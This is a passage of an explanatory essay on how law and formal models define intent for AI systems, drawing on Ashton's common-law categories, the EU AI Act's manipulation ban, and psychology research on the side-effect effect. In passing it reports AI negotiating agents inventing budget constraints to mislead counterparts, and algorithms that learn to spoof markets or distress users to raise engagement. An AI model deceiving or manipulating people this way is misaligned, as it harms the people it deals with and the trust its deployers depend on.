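These labels would let an engineer keep the predictive value of the counterfactual definition without hiding the harms it leaves out. They also address the concern about clean audits, because a company that reported that its system had not aimed at the deaths would also have to report that the system had foreseen and accepted them.

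Even if an engineer writes "intent₁" and "intent₂", someone summarising the report will probably write "intent". Cappelen and David Plunkett raise the related worry that conceptual engineering could produce endless verbal disputes, in which people seem to disagree but only mean different things by the same word. Plain phrases such as "aimed at" and "foreseen and accepted" should keep more of their meaning when someone repeats them without the definitions.

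Labels also don't determine what should follow from each finding. Suppose a regulator requires companies to withdraw any AI system that intends to harm people. If "intends" means "aims at", a system that knowingly harms people to save money can stay in use. If it also covers harms that a system foresees and accepts, the rule might apply to an ambulance-dispatch system that sends its only ambulance to the more urgent of two patients, knowing that the other will get worse. Engineers can accurately report both what a system aims at and what it foresees and accepts, but someone still has to decide which of these the rule should depend on.

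## The case for taking the definition from law

A regulator who has to decide whether a rule about intended harm covers foreseen harm can draw on the courts, which have faced the same question about human defendants. They distinguish direct intent, which means acting in order to bring about a result, from oblique intent, which means causing a result one did not aim at but knew was virtually certain. Ashton argues that a definition of intent for AI should start from these legal concepts.

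One argument for the legal definition is its legitimacy, since judges and legislators have refined it in public over a long time. Ashton, following the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, argues that a computer scientist has no democratic standing to impose a private definition of such a widely shared concept. People could also suspect the scientist of choosing whatever was easiest to program. That suspicion is plausible, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the amount of computation required as one reason for restricting the reference set.

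The rest of the argument is practical. Some laws cannot be applied to an algorithm at all unless we can say what it intended.

### Offences defined by their purpose

For many crimes, intent affects how serious a harmful act is. Killing someone may be murder or manslaughter, depending on the killer's state of mind. But some acts are lawful unless someone does them for a particular purpose. Ashton calls these offences "why-crimes". For example, cutting prices is normal competition, but under Australian law it can be illegal if a company does it to eliminate a competitor.

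*Spoofing* is a why-crime in financial markets. A trader who wants to sell shares places a large order to buy them, which makes demand look strong and pushes the price up. The trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy order. Placing and cancelling orders are both legal, but the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law of 2010, defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to guidance from the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, recklessness is not enough.

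Suppose a bank trains an algorithm to make money within certain risk limits, and the algorithm learns to spoof by placing orders and then cancelling them. Nobody at the bank intended the cancellations. The algorithm can't commit a crime because it is not a legal person, and the bank can't be an accomplice to a crime that nobody committed. Ashton warns that firms would then have a reason to use algorithms wherever the law restrains human traders.

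Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, separates two problems that a definition should solve. A prosecutor needs to establish afterwards what an algorithm intended, and a programmer needs to ensure beforehand that it never intends to break the law. For why-crimes, the programmer can't just block the harmful act, because the bank needs its algorithm to place and cancel orders.

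To tell whether a trading algorithm is spoofing, it is more useful to work out what it would have done if it had been unable to cancel its orders than to count its cancellations. A legitimate algorithm may cancel nearly all its orders because prices keep moving, and a spoofing algorithm may cancel no more than average if it spoofs only occasionally. Suppose a fake buy order raises the price enough to earn the algorithm an extra $5,000, but costs it $20,000 if another trader accepts the order. If the algorithm couldn't cancel, the scheme would lose $15,000, so it would not place the order. An algorithm that was trying to buy would place it anyway.

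The counterfactual definitions work less well in this case. If spoofing is compared only with selling the shares in the normal way, the algorithm intended the price rise, because guaranteeing the rise would let the normal sale earn the extra $5,000 too. But guaranteeing the cancellation of an order it never placed would earn it nothing, so by the definition it did not intend to cancel, and the law requires intent to cancel. If the reference set also includes placing the fake order and leaving it there, the cancellation becomes intended, because guaranteeing it would make that option worth $5,000 as well. A conviction would be hard to defend if it depended on which alternatives an expert witness had listed.

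### Four kinds of intent

By 2022 Ashton had defined four kinds of intent, drawing mainly on the law of England and Wales. The definitions are semi-formal so that they don't tie the law to one type of AI.

An agent has *direct intent* to bring about a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It is able to observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action can foreseeably cause the result.
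- It aims at the result or desires it.

The last condition is the difficult one. Many AI systems assign numerical values to states of the world, and Ashton suggests inferring their aims from those values. For other systems, Ashton proposes a counterfactual test: an agent aims at a result if it would have chosen a different action had the one it chose been unable to produce that result. We applied this test to the trading algorithm.

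It is also very close to the simple test that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rejected, and it fails in the same case. When Louis values both deaths equally, it implies that he aims at neither. The version based on values gives the right answer, because he values both. The computer scientists' work on minimal sets would improve the definition drawn from law here.

*Means-end intent* covers results the agent must bring about to achieve something else it directly intends. Ashton treats it as equal to direct intent, and cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his final aim was to expose corruption.

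*Oblique intent* covers side effects. The agent must directly intend some other result and be almost certain that the side effect will follow from its action or from that result. The definition excludes an agent whose aim is to avoid the side effect. Ashton's example is a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will very probably die with it. The robot knows that death is almost certain, but it does not obliquely intend the death, because it is trying to prevent it.

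Under this definition, the factory system obliquely intended to kill the fish, Bob obliquely intended to destroy Alice's car, and the chairman obliquely intended to harm the environment. The legal concept is therefore closer than the counterfactual one to what most people say about the chairman who does harm. But the chairman who helps the environment also knows what will happen, so he obliquely intended to help it. Fewer than a quarter of those surveyed said that he helped it intentionally. This mismatch rarely matters in criminal courts, because people are not prosecuted for helping.

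Oblique intent also makes the choice of variables matter less. In one of Ashton's 2020 examples, a delivery drone crosses a city divided into nine squares, from one corner to the opposite one, and the middle square is a no-fly zone. The route straight through the zone has a cost of 2.8, and the shortest route around it has a cost of 3.4. If the drone estimated a cost of 2.8, it planned to enter the zone, and Ashton concludes that it directly intended to. If it estimated 3.4 and the wind blew it into the zone, it did not intend to enter.

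In another example, the offence is flying close to a skyscraper that stands between the middle square and the destination. The map has no square for the skyscraper, so the drone cannot value being near it, and Ashton classes the offence as obliquely intended. If a finer map gave the skyscraper its own square, the intent would presumably be direct. But a court that accepts either kind of intent would reach the same verdict with both maps. Likewise, on the looped trolley track, someone who intends the collision and is certain it will kill the man at least obliquely intends his death, however many variables the model has.

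The fourth kind, *ulterior intent*, concerns future actions. An agent has it if it is already committed to acting in a certain way if some situation arises, and would then have direct or oblique intent. Spoofing fits this pattern because the trader must intend to cancel the order when placing it. Ashton concludes that, under the English law on attempts, an AI system with ulterior intent to commit a crime would already be committing one once deployed. This seems too strong, because the system is not a legal person, and because that law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" and a court might well regard deployment as preparation.

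### Distress as a means and as a by-product

Ashton's main example is a video platform whose algorithm learns to maximise viewing time. The algorithm finds that extreme content makes some users "hyper-engaged", and that these users become angry or distressed. Whether it intended the distress depends on how the content, the distress and the viewing time are causally related.

Suppose a hyper-engaged user is worth 10 to the algorithm and any other user is worth 2. Extreme content makes 30 percent of users hyper-engaged, so showing it is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 per user. Ordinary content makes nobody hyper-engaged, so showing it is worth 2 per user.

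In one version, extreme content distresses all users, and the distress keeps 30 percent of them watching. If users were going to be distressed anyway, ordinary content would also be worth 4.4. Under the 2024 definition, the algorithm therefore intended to distress users. Ashton reaches the same result through means-end intent, since hyper-engagement requires distress.

In the other version, extreme content is simply gripping, and nearly everyone who becomes hyper-engaged ends up distressed by it. If the distress were guaranteed, ordinary content would still be worth only 2, so the algorithm did not intend the distress under the 2024 definition, but obliquely intended it under Ashton's.

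Ashton's definition requires only that distress be almost certain *if the algorithm succeeds* in making the user hyper-engaged, so it can apply in this version even though any given user has only about a 30 percent chance of being distressed. The Law Commission for England and Wales used similar wording in 1993. To see the reason for it, suppose that the bomb on the plane has a 30 percent chance of going off. The owner still knows that the passengers will die if the plan works, and it would be odd if using an unreliable bomb were a defence. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states base their criminal law, is narrower here, since a person causes a result "knowingly" only if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it.

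### Seven requirements

Ashton also lists seven requirements that a definition of algorithmic intent must meet to be compatible with criminal law. Ward and colleagues say their 2024 definition satisfies several of them. The table compares all seven with that definition.

| Ashton's requirement | Does the 2024 definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Yes |
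| The result need not be likely | Yes |
| The agent's own beliefs decide what it could foresee | Yes, except in the version based on behaviour, which uses a model of the real environment |
| Intent does not depend on success | Only partly |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Usually, but it depends on the model |
| Near-certain side effects can be obliquely intended | No, by design |
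| Intending a future result requires a commitment to act | Not covered, because the definition models a single decision |

The formal definition can fail to identify intent when an attempt is unsuccessful. Suppose an assassin shoots from so far away that he has one chance in a hundred of hitting his target. If the death is worth 1,000 to him and the trouble of shooting subtracts 1, shooting is worth 9. Not shooting would be worth 10 if the target were certain to die anyway in the one case where the bullet would hit. He would then do better not to shoot, so under the definition he intentionally causes the death in that case. In the other 99 cases, the target lives whether he shoots or not. If he misses, the definition therefore identifies no intended outcome in the case that occurred, but the law would still treat him as having attempted murder. We can fix this by asking whether he thought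 any case was possible in which he would have intentionally caused the death, but the formal definition does not include this step.

The same feature gives a strange result for the video platform when distress is the means. The 2024 definition removes settings that contribute nothing to the agent's reason to act, including the 70 percent of users who are distressed but don't become hyper-engaged. Under this definition, the algorithm intentionally distressed only the users on whom the distress worked, although it treated all users alike and could not tell them apart. A court would be unlikely to accept that the others had suffered an unintended side effect.

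Ward and colleagues use the robot that fetches coffee as their example of means and ends. By their definition, the robot intends to get the beans if the model has a variable for each step. But suppose the model has variables only for the beans and the coffee, and the only alternative to the plan is doing nothing. Guaranteeing the beans would not produce coffee, because a robot that does nothing never runs the machine. Guaranteeing the coffee would be enough by itself. The beans then belong to no minimal set, so by the definition the robot does not intend to get them, even though it can't make coffee without them. Ashton's means-end definition avoids this because it requires only that the beans be necessary.

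### The long shot

In law, an assassin who shoots and kills his target intended the death, even if the shot was unlikely to hit. Ashton takes this case from the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler, who call the assassin the cowardly jackal. In ordinary talk, we might say that he *hoped* to kill his target, as we say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win. The law doesn't make this distinction, because unlikely killings like this one would otherwise go unpunished.

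In *R v Mohan* (1976), an English judge described intent as a decision to bring about the offence as far as it lies within the accused's power. This fits the assassin well, because he has done everything he can to kill his target, and whether he succeeds now depends on luck.

Improbability matters much more for side effects. Suppose the same shot also has one chance in a hundred of hitting a bodyguard, whom the assassin has no wish to harm. He directly intends the target's death, but he doesn't even obliquely intend the bodyguard's, because it is far from certain and his plan could succeed without it. At most he is reckless, meaning he consciously takes an unreasonable risk. So the law has no single probability threshold that an engineer could build into a system. The engineer has to know what the system is aiming at before deciding how likely a result must be to count as intended.

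### What judges tell juries

The argument from legitimacy depends on the law having a worked-out definition for engineers to adopt, which the law of England and Wales mostly lacks. In *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge advised judges to avoid elaborating on what intent means and to "leave it to the jury's good sense". The Law Commission considered several definitions but concluded in 2015 that its proposed reform of offences against the person did not need one. German law also leaves the meaning of intent to the courts.

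English judges give juries some guidance about side effects. Under *R v Woollin* (1999), jurors in a murder trial may not infer intent unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant realised this. Even when they are sure of both, the direction permits them to infer intent but doesn't require it. Ashton's definition of oblique intent turns this permission into a requirement.

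So the law relies partly on ordinary judgments of intention. If jurors use "intention" as people outside court do, a definition that departs from ordinary usage will also conflict with some verdicts. In that case, Ashton's argument for legal definitions partly supports matching ordinary judgments, at least those people make after hearing evidence and a judge's directions.

Ashton also had to choose between competing legal sources. Ashton's definition of oblique intent follows the Law Commission's 1993 wording where *Woollin* is narrower, and adds an exception that the lawyer J. C. Smith proposed. These choices are sensible, but a computer scientist would be making them, not a court or parliament. The legal test has also changed. In 1960 the House of Lords held that people intend the natural consequences of their actions, whether or not they foresee them, but the law soon returned to what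 the defendant actually foresaw. Ashton accepts that these definitions are a starting point, which courts should test and replace if they fail.

Jurors can rely on good sense to judge a human defendant because they share a great deal with that person, including perception and common sense. They share much less with a trading algorithm. A programmer who wants to prevent spoofing also can't consult a jury about every order the algorithm places, so somebody has to write a test in advance. Lawyers can at least recognise and criticise a test based on cases and draft statutes.

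Intent can also be easier to investigate in a machine than in a person. The trial judge in *Moloney* told jurors they could not take the top off a man's head to see what he intended. With an algorithm, investigators can sometimes read the values it assigns to outcomes, as with the drone, or rerun the same situation in a simulator, changing one thing at a time.

But a test that depends on the system's own beliefs favors systems that know less. A model-free system doesn't predict the results of its actions, so it never foresees harm and, under such a test, cannot intend it. Ashton warns that either courts will have to judge such systems by an objective standard, or some designs will never intend to break any law and may protect their owners from prosecution. A company could also give its system a poor model of the world on purpose.

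### Liability without intent

Some legal scholars would use objective standards much more widely. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do, and that liability should not depend on finding any. They propose that courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, where the law would require knowledge or purpose from a human, courts could require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

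Ayres and Balkin start with why the law sometimes considers what a defendant was actually thinking. To win a defamation case in the United States, a public figure must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this protection, people might keep quiet about matters of public importance for fear of being sued. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason doesn't apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

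Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot knew the list was false. They compare the chatbot to a defective product, so its designers would be liable if they were careless in choosing training data, filtering outputs or testing. A person who deliberately prompts a chatbot for defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, would still count as acting with malice. More generally, Ayres and Balkin think that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

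This works well in the factory case. The town downstream could sue the company for carelessly using a process that was bound to kill the fish, and nobody would need to examine what the system intended.

It works less well for spoofing. An honest trading algorithm foreseeably cancels many of its orders, so if a court presumes that it intends the foreseeable consequences of placing them, it looks like a spoofer. If the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the algorithm meant to trade, the court again needs a test of what the algorithm intended. Requiring the bank to take reasonable care to prevent spoofing raises the same problem, because someone has to recognise spoofing to prevent it. Legislators could avoid this by redefining the offence by its effects on the market, but they defined it by purpose partly to avoid punishing ordinary trading.

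*The Phantom Agent* rejects the blanket claim that AI cannot have intentions, and cites Ayres and Balkin as an example of that view. It argues that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that the useful question is when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a given legal purpose. In the American contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he was joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed an intent to sell. A company whose AI agent negotiates a contract can be bound in much the same way, even if no human saw the terms.

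Criminal law is harder, because punishment implies blame. *The Phantom Agent* opposes attributing criminal intent to the AI system itself, which nobody can meaningfully blame or punish. It recommends looking at the decision to deploy the system instead. A developer who knows that a system may cause serious harm and releases it into a high-risk setting without safeguards may be reckless, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. Someone who avoids testing a system for fear of learning what it does may be treated as having known. Legislators could also make it an offence to create an unjustifiable risk by deploying a badly controlled system, even if no harm follows.

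One paper uses 100 negotiations between AI agents to show what deployers can be expected to know. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Given such results, a company that uses AI agents to negotiate can't easily claim it didn't know they might mislead people.

Even so, recklessness at deployment doesn't fully replace intent. US law doesn't recognise reckless spoofing. Ashton suggests that the bank's fault is closer to recklessly *letting* an algorithm spoof. The bank can be reckless in this way without the algorithm being guilty of anything, but a prosecutor must still show that the algorithm was spoofing, which means distinguishing its fake orders from its real ones.

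Soh, in *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, gives a reason for caution about looking for intent in AI systems. People tend to explain behaviour by an agent's character and overlook its situation. Soh argues that lawyers do this when they treat AI systems as autonomous actors, although people write, control and keep rewriting the processes by which the systems decide. A company that blames its algorithm's intentions may benefit from this habit. However, a court can still hold the company responsible after establishing what the algorithm was aiming at.

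Courts have started to apply product liability law to AI. *The Phantom Agent* cites a 2025 federal case in Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which includes a wrongful-death claim against a chatbot company, as part of a move towards judging AI systems by their design and foreseeable use. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, expect AI agents to become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal for humans, and propose designing them to obey human laws. To obey the law on spoofing, an agent would need some way to check its own purposes.

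### The objective or the effect

A 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act shows how a legislature can rely less on intent without giving it up. Ashton analysed the video platform under Article 5 of the draft, which banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Ashton read "in order to" as "with the intent to", so applying the ban required some account of what the algorithm intended. But the draft required intent only for the distortion of behaviour, and the harm only had to be likely. A prosecutor who could show that the algorithm aimed at hyper-engagement, and that this distorted users' behaviour, might not have needed to show that it also aimed at distress.

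The final text is broader. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that a company's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. In one example, a chatbot meant to help people stay healthy exploits vulnerable users by encouraging dangerous amounts of exercise. The ban can apply even though the company offering the chatbot did not intend this.

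Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced an enforcement action under Article 5, so it isn't clear how regulators will apply the wording.

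They will probably still have to consider purpose. According to the European Commission, the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the company or to "the system itself", and a system may learn manipulative techniques without any human wanting it to. But a system does not count as using purposefully manipulative techniques if its manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company has taken suitable precautions. A regulator investigating the video platform may therefore have to find out whether the algorithm was manipulating users in order to keep them watching, or whether the manipulation was a by-product of pursuing another goal.

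## Is it a mistake that morality affects judgments of intention?

A regulator appalled by what a video platform's algorithm did to users may be quicker to conclude that the algorithm did it intentionally. Ordinary people seem to judge this way. Most say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally, although he was equally indifferent to both. If this side-effect asymmetry is a bias, a formal definition is right to leave it out, but if it comes from a correct grasp of what "intentionally" means, the definition is missing part of the concept.

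Researchers often discuss this question using linguistics' distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, which is how she uses it, sometimes while tired or distracted. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and gets the verb wrong still knows the grammar. Likewise, the asymmetry might be part of people's competence with the concept of intentional action, or it might be an error in applying the concept. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, argues that experiments can't settle which it is until researchers agree on what conceptual competence is. But experiments can test particular explanations of the asymmetry, because these predict different results.

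The dispute is mostly about the word "intentionally". Knobe and Burra conclude that people apply "intention" based on the agent's state of mind, so the dispute matters less for a definition that covers only the intention with which someone acts.

### Explanations that treat it as a mistake

People may want to blame the chairman and adjust their other judgments to fit. The psychologist Mark Alicke found a similar pattern in 1992, using a story about a speeding driver who has an accident. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people were more likely to blame the driver for causing the accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing to hide an anniversary present. His reason for hurrying did not affect how the accident happened.

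According to Díaz and colleagues, Alicke explains such results by arguing that a bad impression of someone puts people into a "blame validation mode", in which they interpret the evidence to support the blame they already want to assign. The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer used this idea to explain the chairman's case. Emotion can strengthen the wish to blame, but Alicke distinguishes the two, since people can disapprove of someone calmly.

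Another explanation is that people answer without thinking carefully. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The harm may prompt a quick "yes" that people would revise if they stopped to consider that the chairman wasn't trying to cause it.

When people are asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, they may also assume that the researcher really wants to know whether the chairman is to blame, and answer that question instead. They would then not be mistaken about the concept of intention, but we would learn little about it from their answers.

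### Explanations that treat it as competence

Knobe argues in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* that moral considerations are part of the basic competencies people use to make sense of the world. One version of this idea is that norms determine which alternatives people compare with what happened. Under Quillien and German's definition, for example, people imagine a chairman who cares about the environment and ask whether he would have acted differently.

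This explanation predicts that the effect should extend well beyond morality and intention. Phillips and Knobe, in *The psychological representation of modality*, report that judgments about physical law, morality and probability often have the same impact, and suggest that people use all three when they think about possibilities. Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, show that the asymmetry also appears in concepts other than intentional action. Further evidence comes from changing which alternatives people consider. Sytsma (2023), in *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, re-examines an experiment in which Phillips and colleagues removed the moral information from a story and asked people what the agent could have done differently. This affected judgments of causation in much the same way as changing the morality of the action did.

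A different defence is that we learn more about a person when she breaks a norm than when she follows one. Someone who follows a norm may just be doing what everyone does, while someone who breaks it probably has a reason of her own. This inference is sensible when we have to guess what a person is thinking, but it explains the chairman's case less well, because he says exactly what he cares about.

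*The Normative Function of Intentional Action* (Kelley, 2026) argues that we use "intentional" as a quick stand-in for "worth evaluating". We need a shortcut because we notice far more events than we could ever evaluate, and we usually know little about their background. For example, you might hear one person greet another and learn only weeks later that the greeting caused offence. Intentional actions suit this purpose because we can usually recognize them at a glance, they are the actions that praise and blame can most easily change, and they reveal a lot about the person.

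Kelley thinks people using this shortcut usually ignore the moral context, because working it out takes effort. But the chairman's story gives them that context, so they use it. The moral context makes a difference only when the agent has moderate control. Forgetting a partner's birthday may well deserve criticism, but nobody calls it intentional, because the person exercised no conscious control over it.

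The table gives the main prediction of each explanation.

| Explanation | Is the asymmetry a mistake? | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to blame | Yes | People call an effect intentional when they want to blame someone for it |
| Emotion | Yes | Anger makes people readier to call harm intentional |
| Fast thinking | Yes | Distraction widens the gap between harm and help, and reflection narrows it |
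| Norms select the alternatives | No | Breaking any norm has the effect, even if nobody is hurt |
| "Intentional" means roughly "worth evaluating" | No | Good and bad effects both seem more intentional than neutral ones |

### Testing the role of emotion

Some early evidence against the emotional explanation was that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, show the same asymmetry as everyone else, as do people with psychopathic traits. But Díaz and colleagues point out that both groups can still get angry, often more than other people, so the researchers tested anger directly.

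In the first study, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about how easily they get angry and then judged the chairman. Among those who read about the harm, the more irritable people were slightly less likely to call it intentional, with a correlation of −0.27. In the second study, 238 people wrote about either something that had made them extremely angry or going grocery shopping, and then judged both stories. The median gap between their ratings for harm and help was 16 points in the angry group and 17 in the shopping group, on a scale from −10 to +10.

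Those ratings were already close to the maximum for harm, so anger could not raise them much. The third study therefore described people with better aims, such as a city planner who reduces pollution knowing that this will increase unemployment. Each of the 215 participants first wrote about something infuriating, something funny or a shopping trip. The median rating for intentionality was 6 out of 8, and the writing task made no detectable difference.

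These experiments count against the emotional explanation, but they don't test the effect of strong anger well. At the end of the second study, the median anger in the angry group was 1 on a scale from 0 to 8. Anger about something else also differs from anger at the chairman.

Díaz and colleagues found that people who blamed the chairman more were more likely to say he harmed the environment intentionally (a correlation of 0.68). They suggest that an unemotional wish to blame may partly explain the asymmetry. But every explanation predicts this correlation, since people who think someone did harm intentionally have more reason to blame him.

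Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) reached a different conclusion about emotion in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, where they argue that harm and help involve separate processes. In one experiment, 386 people judged the chairman's two stories and a neutral one, in which he knows his plan will turn a product yellow and doesn't care. People reported much weaker emotional reactions to the yellow product than to the helped environment, but rated the colour change as more intentional than the help. Emotion alone therefore can't explain the pattern.

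This result also counts against Kelley's claim that people call both good and bad effects intentional more readily than neutral ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because changing a product's colour may seem more like part of the plan than helping the environment does.

Ngo and colleagues then scanned the brains of 16 people as they judged 40 pairs of stories. Afterwards, the participants rated their emotional reaction to each story, how common such behaviour is, and how much blame or credit the person in it deserved. Stronger negative reactions went with higher ratings of intentionality for harm, but not for help. For help, ratings of intentionality were lower when people thought the behaviour was rare, but rarity made no difference for harm. After the researchers accounted for both factors, they no longer found a significant effect of harm versus help on ratings of intentionality.

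They also found that people with more activity in the amygdala, a region associated with emotion, reacted more negatively and rated harm as more intentional. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because sixteen people is a small sample for comparing one person with another. The researchers also chose points in the amygdala where activity already correlated with the ratings of intentionality, which made a link easier to find. Díaz and colleagues add that the amygdala responds to new material as well as to emotion, and that people may have used the emotion scale to express an unemotional opinion of the harm.

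According to Ngo and colleagues, a model in which blame affects judgments of intentionality fits their data better than one in which those judgments affect blame. But participants judged intentionality before blame, and the researchers did not vary how much blame participants felt, so it is hard to establish the direction of influence from these data. Across the two papers, emotional reactions seem to go with judgments that harm is intentional, but attempts to change those judgments by changing people's mood have failed.

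### Children and an arbitrary rule

Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, tested whether the asymmetry depends on morality at all. They showed animated stories to 54 German children aged four and five. In one, a girl called Anna wants to let a mouse out of its cage to play with it. Her sister warns her that the bunny will come out too. Anna says she only wants to play with the mouse, and opens the cage.

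Half the children heard that the bunny's escape made a baby either happy or frightened, and that Anna said she didn't care what happened to the baby. The other half heard that the story took place in Filla Land, where a funny rule says either that bunnies are supposed to run around the room or that they aren't supposed to. The researchers asked whether Anna had caused the side effect intentionally.

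The children said yes more often when the side effect broke a norm, though still only about half the time. The type of norm made no detectable difference. Earlier studies of children had described the character's attitude differently in the good and bad versions, which might have produced the asymmetry by itself. Rakoczy and colleagues kept the attitude the same.

These results fit the view that norms select the alternatives, and they count against explanations that apply only to moral harm. They also make it less likely that people are really answering a question about blame, because children of this age are not yet good at working out what a speaker implies. But they don't rule out that a wish to find fault influences the children's answers, since a four-year-old may well want to tell Anna off for breaking a silly rule.

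If the asymmetry appears so early, it may be part of how the concept of intentional action normally develops. Iijima and Ota (2014), in *How (not) to draw philosophical implications from the cognitive nature of concepts*, compare this evidence with a study of autistic adults who have no general difficulty with language or intelligence but often find it hard to understand other people's minds in complex situations. If the asymmetry came from the core ability to understand minds, we might expect these adults not to show it, but they do. Iijima and Ota suggest that it may instead come from a separate rule of thumb, and conclude that the evidence so far conflicts.

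### More time to think

If the asymmetry comes from fast thinking, people should show more of it when they are distracted. In *The Dual Process model*, Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025) asked 195 people to memorise a pattern of dots while judging side effects on a scale from 0 to 7. In a second experiment, with 233 people, those who had to remember dots also had only six seconds for each judgment. The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment.

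| | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dots and no time limit | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Easy pattern, six seconds | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Hard pattern, six seconds | 5.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

Distraction and hurry widened the gap, as the explanation predicts, but mainly by lowering the ratings for helpful side effects. The researchers had also expected higher ratings for harmful ones, but the increase was small and not statistically significant. In the first experiment, only the ratings for helpful side effects changed, falling from 3.3 to about 2.1.

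Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that the ratings for harm were already near their limit, but an average of 5 out of 7 leaves some room for them to rise. The ratings for help are also a problem for the view that reflection brings people closer to the formal definitions. Under those definitions, an indifferent agent intends neither the harm nor the help, yet people with time to think were more willing than hurried people to call the help intentional. Hurry made the gap between harm and help larger, but people who had as long as they liked still showed a gap of more than two points.

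*How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that reflection affects judgments of harm. In the study, 172 people answered questionnaires about how they think and rated how intentional either eight harmful or eight helpful side effects were. People who described themselves as more analytical or more open-minded rated the harmful side effects as less intentional, with correlations of −0.34 and −0.32. Each trait accounts for about a tenth of the variation in those ratings. People who took longer to answer also gave lower ratings for harm. None of these measures was related to ratings of the helpful side effects.

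These are only correlations, and people who enjoy careful thinking may also differ from others in other ways. The participants also judged some logical arguments whose conclusions were believable but did not follow. Their skill at this task, which measures reasoning more directly than a questionnaire does, did not correlate significantly with their ratings. Pinillos and colleagues had earlier found less asymmetry among people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, but Ngo and colleagues failed to replicate that result with 283 participants.

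These experiments suggest that quick reactions affect the size of the asymmetry. They don't show that it would disappear if people were calm and thought carefully, as they would need to if the whole asymmetry were to be dismissed as a performance error. The competence explanations have problems too. Kelley, for example, notes that some cultures show the reverse asymmetry, and suggests that they may prioritize praise over blame. That is possible, but unless researchers measure a culture's priorities separately, the theory could explain almost any pattern this way.

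### From competence to a definition

Even if the asymmetry is part of people's competence, it doesn't follow that a definition of intent should include it. Iijima and Ota argue that competence describes how people do think, not how they ought to. In a familiar illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Human vision is working normally, but a ruler should still give the same length for both lines.

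The comparison works for an engineer who wants to predict a system's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to know what "intentionally" means, because the word's meaning depends on how competent speakers use it.

A formal definition can also include norms explicitly, without imitating people's reactions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this by letting the reference set include the moral choice, as in the case of the man who saves George and keeps his new shoes clean. Doing so is worth 9 to him, while saving Tom and Jim and ruining the shoes is worth 8.5. He values a life at 10 and clean shoes at 10.5.

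To find out what he intended, we look for the smallest guarantee that would make an alternative worth at least 9.

| What is guaranteed | Doing nothing | Saving Tom and Jim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.5 |
| George lives | 10 | 18.5 |
| The shoes stay clean | 0 | 19 |
| Both | 10 | 29 |

Doing nothing becomes good enough once George's life is guaranteed, and also guaranteeing clean shoes adds nothing. Saving Tom and Jim becomes good enough if the shoes are certain to stay clean. So the rescuer intended to save George in either case, but he counts as intending to keep the shoes clean only when the reference set includes the moral choice of saving Tom and Jim.

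Adding the moral choice doesn't mean that he intended Tom and Jim to die. If Tom were certain to die anyway, trying to save both men would be worth only 8.5 − 10 = −1.5, which would give him even less reason to switch. His departure from the norm shows what he was protecting, but it doesn't mean he intended every bad result of his choice.

The norm need not be moral. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The money has a utility of 5 for him, and working has a utility of -1. One job would also impress his girlfriend, which adds 3, and the other would please his parents, which adds 2. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total utility of 7.

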